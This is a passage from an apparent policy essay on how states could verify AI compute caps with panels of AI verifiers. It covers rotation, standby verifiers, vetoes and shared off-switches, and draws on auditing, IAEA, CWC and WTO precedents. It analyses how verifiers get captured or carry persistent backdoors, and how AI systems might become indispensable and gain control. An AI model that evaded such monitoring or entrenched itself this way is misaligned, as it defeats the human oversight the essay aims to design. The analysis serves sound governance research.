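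The result is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and rating levels. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings. The evidence is too weak to show that competition ruined credit ratings, but it does not support the hope that adding a verifier paid by the inspected party would make the others more honest.

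Becker and Milbourn also describe a change to a rule that resembles a panel's threshold. Until July 2005, a widely used bond index counted a bond as investment grade only if both S&P and Moody's did. The index then added Fitch and used the middle of the three ratings. If S&P and Moody's disagreed about whether a company's bond was investment grade, it could now qualify with a good rating from Fitch, which the company paid. On a panel of three with majority rule, B would be in the same position if it could hire the third verifier.

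### Compulsory rotation and joint audits

Companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts. Since 2016, the European Union has barred firms from auditing the same listed company, bank or insurer for more than ten years in a row. Member states may allow 20 years if the company puts the work out to tender, or 24 if it then uses two firms jointly. The outgoing firm cannot audit the company again for four years, but the company still largely chooses the replacement.

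In a laboratory experiment by Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001), participants who played auditors were less willing to slant their reports in the managers' favour when they knew rotation was required. But in Italy, which has required auditor rotation for decades, Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of real companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a forced change than later. New auditors need time to learn where a company's accounts are likely to go wrong.

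In a joint audit, two firms divide the work, review each other's share and sign one report. Denmark required this of listed companies until 2005. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017) found that joint audits cost Danish companies more, with no clear gain in quality. One possible reason is that each firm leaves the effort to the other, which can happen in a theoretical model by Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014), particularly when a large firm works with a small one. Verifiers would have less opportunity to do this if each examined the whole case and sealed its report before seeing the others'.

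### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their systems. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

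Anthropic can still remove confidential information. It did so in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say that evidence had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it.

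A committee of the British parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to supply the unredacted report and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. A, B and C could hardly accept such an arrangement from one another, because if B's verifier cleared B and B then withheld the readings, A would have only the verifier's word.

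OpenAI, by contrast, published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in September in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On 16 November, the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's description of what each will do.

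| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, probably, its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; may not publish results on internal-only models |
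| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The assessors mostly divide the work. Apollo Research and METR both look for misbehaviour in training, so their findings may overlap a little, but nobody is due to repeat Transluce's review of the internal tests. Four verifiers that each took a quarter of B's logs could check more material than one verifier, but they couldn't correct one another's mistakes, so with the error rates used earlier they would still miss 10 per cent of breaches.

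METR works at both companies. Earlier in the year, it also assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. Using one assessor makes the companies easier to compare, but any blind spot in its methods would affect all four.

OpenAI controls much of the process. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce can report what OpenAI refused and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

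In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that the approach might achieve little if assessors lacked access or resources, or if companies gave little weight to their findings.

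Even an assessor that takes no money from a company has some reason to avoid offending it if it needs the company's permission for access. METR relies on donations and takes no funding from AI companies, although it uses a significant amount of free computing credit from them. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Nothing suggests that METR has softened its findings. In the letter, White calls them serious and cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. But the company could decline to invite METR back.

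### Drawing verifiers from a pool

The Gujarat reforms suggest that A, B and C should separate the powers to hire a verifier, pay it and check its work. The states could certify a pool of verifiers, draw three by lot, pay them from a common fund and have independent inspectors repeat some of the readings.

How well the draw works depends on who is in the pool. Suppose three verifiers are drawn from a pool of six, two of which secretly favour B. There is a 20 per cent chance that both are drawn, which would let B block every finding under majority rule. If B controls admission and fills four of the six places, its chance of getting at least two of the three seats rises to 80 per cent. Drawing lots mostly moves the power to choose to whoever decides which candidates qualify. The states could base that decision on how candidates perform on staged breaches with known answers, marked by people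 rather than by the verifiers already serving. Giving each state the right to reject candidates would be another check.

States may be unwilling to let a lottery decide whether their own verifier serves. Each state could instead build two verifiers and let the lottery decide which one serves. Both might favour the state that built them, so the lottery would only prevent that state from choosing the version best suited to a particular inspection.

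### Replacing a verifier, step by step

*Rotation* means replacing a verifier on a schedule or by lot, whether or not it has failed. No treaty has yet rotated AI verifiers. A workable procedure would probably need these steps.

1. *The states keep the record.* They hold the raw readings, signed reports, calibration tests and list of unanswered questions, in formats that any verifier can read. European law makes outgoing auditors give their successors access to relevant information, but states that distrust a verifier shouldn't have to rely on its cooperation. The successor should study the readings before it sees its predecessor's conclusions.

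2. *Two standbys work on live evidence.* They receive the same readings as the serving verifiers and submit sealed reports that don't count. They also make a leak of B's secrets more likely. At the leak rate used earlier, going from three verifiers to five raises the yearly chance of at least one leak from 14.3 to 22.6 per cent.

3. *The states compare the standbys with the panel during a trial period.* Fifty inspections would show whether a standby works reliably and raises too many false alarms. They would reveal very little about missed breaches. If one run in ten breaks the cap, the fifty would include about five breaches, of which a verifier with a 10 per cent miss rate would overlook half of one on average and a verifier with a 20 per cent miss rate would overlook one. The trial therefore has to include many staged breaches.

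4. *A lot decides which standby takes over.* Each state seals a number, and all open them together. An even total selects one standby and an odd total the other. If even one state picks odd or even at random and keeps it secret, the others can't steer the result. As with sealed reports, refusing to open a number has to cost a state something, such as its right to propose the next candidate.

5. *One verifier leaves at a time.* The other two keep their experience of B's data centres. The states cancel the departing verifier's access, and its builder must return or destroy B's data.

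6. *Independent inspectors recheck a random share of its recent findings.* The successor is a poor choice for this job, because it might exaggerate its predecessor's faults to look better, or overlook them in the hope of similar treatment later. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the readings could never compete for the plants' audits.

The prospect of this last check may improve a verifier's work more than the replacement does, because the builder can no longer assume that its old reports will stay unexamined.

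### How long a verifier should serve

B *captures* a verifier when the verifier comes to serve B's interests or B learns to fool it reliably. The states want to replace a verifier before that happens, but the new one will have less experience. Suppose a new verifier misses 20 per cent of breaches in its first year and 10 per cent in each later year. Suppose also that B has the same chance of capturing it at the end of each year, and that a captured verifier misses all of B's breaches.

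| Length of term | Average share missed, 2% chance of capture a year | Average share missed, 10% chance of capture a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 years | 15.9% | 19.5% |
| 3 years | 15.1% | 22.0% |
| 5 years | 15.5% | 28.3% |
| 10 years | 18.7% | 42.4% |

Any term between two and five years gives much the same result if capture is unlikely, but long terms give much worse results if it is likely. Nobody knows how likely an AI verifier is to be captured, and the states would find it hard to measure because a captured verifier's reports look normal. This is a reason to prefer terms of two or three years, which do tolerably well in either case.

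Having each verifier work as a standby before its term could change this calculation. If a year on standby completely removed the first-year weakness, one-year terms would be best in both columns, with only 10 per cent of breaches missed. An accountant can't learn a client's business nearly as well while another firm does the audit. A standby AI system can read all the same evidence at the same time as the active verifier, so states might lose much less experience through rotation than companies do. The states would still need enough builders to supply a new verifier every year.

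### Successors with the same model or memory

Whether rotation ends B's influence depends on where that influence lies. If B has learned which disguises fool the model, the states need a different model. If the builder wants to please B, a new version from the same builder won't help. And if the verifier's notes record B's excuses for its missing logs as settled facts, a completely different model that starts from those notes may accept those excuses too.

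Suppose the capture is in the model itself, as with a backdoor, and the chance of capture is 2 per cent a year. Over ten years, a verifier that the states never replace misses 18.7 per cent of breaches on average. Replacing it every three years with an unrelated one reduces this to 15.6 per cent. If each successor is instead a retrained descendant that keeps the backdoor and inherits its predecessor's memory, the figure stays at 18.7 per cent. If the descendant keeps the backdoor but starts without that memory, the figure rises to 21.3 per cent, because the predecessor's experience is lost.

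Even verifiers from different builders may descend from the same model. A successor may also pick up its predecessor's habits if its builder trains it on the old reports, and the builder would be tempted to do so because they are the largest set of worked examples available. The states could withhold the reports and let the successor train on raw readings and staged cases, where the states know the right answers.

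They can test for the problem before a successor takes over. Suppose the outgoing verifier missed 50 of 500 staged breaches, and the candidate also misses 10 per cent overall. If their errors are independent, the candidate should miss about 5 of those 50. With the correlation of 0.26 used earlier, it should miss about 17. If it misses 45, B could keep using nearly all the disguises that worked before.

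## Vetoes held by states

A well-chosen successor helps the states only if they can install it. Premise 5 of the argument for several verifiers is that states can remove or overrule a verifier and cope with the result. A *state veto* is the right of one state, or a specified minority of states, to block or stop a verifier, a finding or an action. It can protect the states from a bad verifier, but it can also shield a cheating state from proper verification.

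### Four things a state might block

Suppose C's verifier reports that B broke the cap. B might want to keep that verifier off the panel, reject its finding, block any penalty, or shut the verifier down. These are separate powers, and the states could grant some without the others.

| Veto over | How it limits a verifier | How it protects a violator |
|---|---|---|
| Who serves | Keeps out a verifier that a state suspects of spying or bias | The inspected party rejects the verifier that knows its tricks |
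| A finding | Stops a false accusation from standing | The accused state or its ally rejects a true one |
| The response | Leaves people to decide on penalties | An ally blocks every penalty |
| Continued operation | Ends a captured verifier's power | Nobody is left to check |

The veto over continued operation is the strongest check on a verifier, but it is also the one a cheating state would be most tempted to use, because its chips could keep running unmonitored. The states could remove this temptation by making the chips stop whenever the verifier stops. But honest states would then lose the use of their own data centres too, so they would hesitate longer before stopping a bad verifier.

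A veto over findings is the hardest to justify. Whether B's chips ran at 48 per cent of their full rate is a question of fact, and a state that doubts the figure can ask for another measurement. The veto would also do a lot of harm if the states had agreed to respond only to the panel's combined finding. With independent errors and majority rule, the panel catches 97 per cent of breaches. If vetoes blocked one in ten findings against B, only 87 per cent of breaches would lead to a response, which is too few when a secret lead is worth 20 points.

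A veto over the response at least leaves the facts on record, and it prevents a verifier's mistake from triggering sanctions automatically. The states should probably keep it but bar the accused state from using it.

### Refusing individual inspectors

The IAEA's rules have long let a state object to an individual inspector, even one already at work there. The director general then proposes someone else, and can refer repeated refusals to the agency's board if they would impede inspections.

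In September 2023, Iran used this right to remove about a third of the agency's core group of experienced inspectors for the country, including experts on uranium enrichment, according to Grossi (2023) in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*. He said that the step was formally permitted but directly and severely affected the agency's work. *U.S. Statement* (2023) suggested that Iran might be retaliating against particular inspectors for doing their jobs. The board took no action at its November meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*.

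Iran could weaken the inspections this way without ending them. B could do the same to a panel, even if the states draw verifiers by lot. In the earlier example, B broke the cap, and one honest verifier in five would have cleared it by mistake. If B knows how each candidate would read its meters, the right to refuse one draw raises its chance of a clean report from 20 to 36 per cent, and the right to refuse three raises it to 59 per cent.

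B may also have good reason to refuse a verifier, for instance if it suspects that A's verifier leaks secrets. The states could therefore allow each party one or two refusals a year, and require it to use them before anyone knows which data centre the verifier will inspect. Human inspectors could also recheck more of B's readings after each refusal, so that B would gain less by removing a good verifier.

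### Stopping a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it hard to block an inspection. Under Article IX, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council's members vote against it within 12 hours, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected can vote.

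The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If both the accuser and the accused sit on the council, the other 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them decline to oppose it. If 31 votes were instead needed to start an inspection, the accused state's friends could block it by persuading nine members not to support it, rather than having to persuade 31 to oppose it.

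This veto limits inspectors but gives little help to a violator. The inspected state has other protections, including the right to shield secrets unrelated to the treaty. If a request proves abusive, the council can consider making the accuser pay some of the costs.

Even so, states might not use a right that is easy to exercise. The United States and its allies launched missiles at Syrian sites in April 2018. Paul Walker, an arms control expert, later asked why the US government hadn't requested an inspection if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses his question.

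A, B and C couldn't copy the rule that three quarters of members must vote to stop an inspection. With three members, that means all three, but if A accused B, only C could vote, so the members could never stop an inspection. That might suit A and B if they trust the inspectors. Otherwise they would need more members, or a neutral official to screen requests.

### Russia and the Syria investigation

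The UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism in August 2015 to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. Both Russia and the United States supported it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*, Russia later rejected its findings, some of which blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally.

The mechanism needed the council's approval to continue, and any of the five permanent members could veto it. Russia vetoed a one-year extension on 24 October 2017, two days before the mechanism blamed Syria for the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. It vetoed another on 16 November. The next day, Japan proposed a 30-day extension (United Nations, *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism*, 2017). Twelve of the 15 members voted in favour, but Russia vetoed it, and the mandate ran out at midnight.

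Russia's ambassador said the council shouldn't rubber-stamp baseless accusations and that any extension had to correct fundamental flaws. His American counterpart said Russia was shielding Syria. Whichever of them was right, the veto rule was a problem because it gave the same power to a state stopping a biased investigator and to one protecting a guilty ally.

Russia's veto prevented new findings until other states bypassed it, but it left the existing findings in place. In June 2018, the members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, met in a special session, where no state has a veto. Reuters' *Russia Envoy* (2018) reports that they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation assign blame, more than the two thirds they needed. Russia, Iran and Syria were among those opposed.

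The OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, also covered earlier attacks that the old mechanism had not reported on. The OPCW's new team later found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces were responsible for several attacks in March 2017. The Executive Council then adopted a decision against Syria by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

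Authorising the substitute took about seven months, and it could use an organisation that already had chemists, laboratories and a fact-finding mission in Syria. It also worked under a different voting rule. A standby verifier that needed B's approval to start would not have helped A in the same position.

### Empty seats at the World Trade Organization

The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) heard appeals in trade disputes. It had seven seats and needed at least three members to hear a case. The United States blocked new appointments, which require consensus, and the body lost its quorum in December 2019.

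The United States has kept this up for years. On 24 February 2026 it blocked a proposal from 130 members for the 95th time, as Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reported. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports the hundredth refusal. The American explanation, in USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), is that the WTO still hasn't addressed the country's fundamental concerns about how it settles disputes. (USTR is the office of the US Trade Representative.)

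The power to veto appointments thus became a power to stop the body from operating. It also protects states that lose at the first stage, because they can appeal to the empty body and leave the case unfinished. The encyclopedia article *Appellate Body* counts 32 such appeals by April 2025, two by the United States and eleven against it. Kanth reports that at the February meeting the United States appealed a ruling on its own tax credits to the body it was keeping empty.

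Rotation would make a panel of AI verifiers especially vulnerable to vetoes over appointments. Suppose one of three verifiers leaves each year and any state can block its replacement. By blocking every replacement, a single state could leave the panel with one verifier after two years, too few for a majority of three.

Filling a vacant seat automatically, by lot from the certified pool, would be safer than letting the departing verifier stay until the states agreed on a successor. If it stayed, whichever state the departing verifier favoured would block every candidate. A finding could also stay in force while it is under appeal.

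In 2020, the European Union and 15 other members set up an alternative, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Seun argues in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* that this arrangement is a better guide to the future of trade disputes than the WTO's ministerial conference of March 2026. But the arrangement covers only the states that join. If A and C set up a new panel without B, they could inspect each other's data centres but not B's.

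### Ten states and a shared off-switch

States can also use a threshold rule, which lets several states together stop a verifier, whereas a veto lets one state stop it alone. If any three of ten states can stop a verifier, it keeps running when no more than two vote to stop it. Engineers can build this rule into hardware by splitting a digital key into ten parts, any three of which are enough to send the stop signal.

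Suppose that in a crisis each of ten states has a 10 per cent chance of voting to stop an honest system, perhaps because it has bad intelligence or something to hide. If someone has captured the system, each state has a 60 per cent chance of voting to stop it. Those that don't either haven't noticed the capture or think that stopping the system would do too much harm. The first two columns of results assume that the states decide independently, and the last two assume that three of them are allies who always vote the wrong way.

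| Votes needed to stop the system | Honest system stopped | Captured system left running | Honest system stopped, with three allies against it | Captured system left running, with three allies protecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 0.01% | 100% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.2% | 100% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 1.2% | 100% | 9.6% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 5.5% | 52% | 29% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 17% | 15% | 58% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 37% | 2.6% | 84% |
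| 10 | almost never | 99% | almost never | 100% |

If the states decide independently, a threshold of three or four votes works fairly well. The choice between them depends on how bad each mistake would be. If the system is honest in 95 of every 100 crises, three is better than four only if leaving a captured system running is at least 26 times as bad as stopping an honest one. Someone who expects a captured system to take power permanently will easily accept that ratio, but someone who mainly fears that the agreement will collapse probably won't.

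Alliances make the choice of threshold much harder. If three allies want to stop an honest system, they succeed 15 per cent of the time even with a threshold of five. If they want to protect a captured system, it stays running 58 per cent of the time at the same threshold. No single threshold solves both problems, so the states would have to consider which of them usually vote together before choosing one.

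The states could use one threshold for a short pause and another for a permanent stop. For example, three votes might suspend the system for 30 days, while six would keep it off. If an investigation during the pause raised each state's chance of recognising a captured system from 60 to 90 per cent, and the states again decided independently, they would fall short of six votes only 0.2 per cent of the time. Limiting how often each state could join a pause would prevent three allies from suspending the system every month.

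### Switching off the data centres

A 2026 proposal for a multi-sovereign deterrence strategy would apply such a threshold to the computers themselves. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced AI computing into a few guarded facilities and monitor its use. The organisation could punish violations by restricting access to its models and chips, and harsher penalties would need wider support among members.

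The member states would hold their own remote off-switches. Roughly 30 per cent of them together could shut down computing facilities, although the proposal allows for a higher figure, possibly above half. A large enough minority could also impose a pause on AI development against the organisation's wishes. These thresholds are meant to prevent a majority from shielding a dangerous project or a handful of states from shutting everything down.

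In the ten-state example, 30 per cent is three states, and the table supports the proposal only if no three of them are close allies. If A, B and C were the only members, each would make up more than 30 per cent of the membership, so a single state's veto would again be enough. Global membership would make it harder for one alliance to reach 30 per cent, but the United States and China might refuse to let a group of much smaller countries shut down their data centres.

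As a last resort, states with suitable weapons could attack the facilities, which would stand far from cities. The proposal treats this as a check on the organisation, since it would work even if someone had captured every official channel. Such an attack could start a war, and a state might launch one because of a false report.

In the earlier *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states already deter one another from seeking AI dominance because each could sabotage a rival's project. They too propose "joint off-switches", along with verification, to make this standoff more stable, but they mention the switches in a single sentence and give no voting rule. The multi-sovereign proposal adds a voting rule and applies the switches to the supervising organisation as well as to rival projects.

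In both schemes, a state that loses a vote can still resort to sabotage or force. A high threshold might therefore prevent wrongful shutdowns by vote but lead a frightened state to attack instead. This is an argument for letting a small minority order at least a brief pause.

Neither scheme is mainly about stopping a verifier. If A and C switch off only the verifier watching B's chips, B can continue a forbidden run, which it couldn't do if they switched off the chips themselves.

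### A veto that nobody can afford to use

The main objection to relying on vetoes is that states may have them and still be unable to use them. They won't remove an indispensable verifier, and whoever controls it will know that. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar danger on a larger scale, in which automated systems "become indispensable" and gradually acquire effective control.

In the ten-year example, each state lost 6 points when the only verifier was removed, so a right to remove it would not protect states from misconduct that lost them 5 points. The state that acts may also be blamed while the others share the benefit, which could make each state much less likely to vote to stop a captured system. With ten states and a threshold of three votes, if each state's chance of voting to stop the system falls from 60 to 30 per cent, the chance that it keeps running rises from 1.2 to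 38 per cent.

The natural response is to keep a substitute verifier ready. With a working substitute, each state lost only 1 point over ten years by removing the verifier, so a threat to remove it would be believable. The substitute might also make the states willing to vote again. Having one therefore matters more than the exact wording of the veto, which is a reason to fund standby verifiers before spending months negotiating voting rules.

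Short pauses help for the same reason. If both states raced for a month while the verifier was off, each would lose about 0.17 points by the same scoring. This assumes neither state gains a lasting lead in that month, which is hard to be sure of when a secret lead might be worth 20 points.

### Decisions that come too fast

Officials also need time to use a veto. B's 10,000 chips, running at 48 per cent of their full rate, take 96 days to reach the cap, so diplomats could meet several times before the breach. A million such chips would reach it in about 23 hours. A council with 12 hours to decide would use about half of that time, even if the verifier raised the alarm at the start.

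The problem is worse if an AI system makes many decisions itself. Suppose it approves 10,000 computing jobs a day, 20 of them wrongly, and officials check 50 of these approvals at random each day. They have about a 10 per cent chance of finding a bad approval on any one day and a 63 per cent chance within ten days. They would probably notice a pattern of small abuses before long, but they could easily miss a single approval that mattered more than all the others.

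One answer is to let urgent decisions take effect immediately but expire. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes this for a coalition led by the United States and China. The head of the coalition's technical body could tighten the limits on AI training at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either country could veto it.

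Under the draft, the effect of a veto depends on what it applies to. Larger permitted training runs would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either country could stop a run. But either country could also veto the technical body's decisions, apparently including an order to pause one of that country's own runs, and so could protect a developer.

Temporary decisions work well if the states can undo them. For example, they can restart a data centre after a mistaken shutdown, though the owner will have lost money. But if a verifier approves a training job and B finishes the model and copies it elsewhere, the states can't take it back. The agreement could require a second verifier to approve decisions that can't be undone before they take effect. This check could be as fast as the original decision, but it would be less reliable if the two verifiers shared errors.

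### When a substitute doesn't help

A substitute verifier makes a veto practical only if the states can tell when they need the substitute, and they can't if all three verifiers miss the same problems. Even if the states come to distrust all three, substitutes built from the same models may be no better.

A substitute also can't do much if B controls the building. Iran has not let the IAEA into the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025 (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The only Iranian site the agency inspected in the latest quarter was the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran says that talks on monitoring can't proceed while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that inspectors are ready to return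 and face no technical obstacle.

Those four governments also complain that the agency has been unable to track Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. Inspectors who return will have to work out what happened while they were away. A gap in checking B's data centre could do similar lasting damage, because B might finish a training run, move the model and delete the logs. The states should therefore keep the power meters and network recorders running while they replace a verifier, so that its successor can examine the missing period.

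Switching to a substitute verifier works when the states have suspended the original themselves and state B is still cooperating. If B cuts off the meters and locks the doors, no substitute will get in, however many good ones state A has ready. A would have to rely on its intelligence services and decide how long to keep to the cap without knowing what B was doing.
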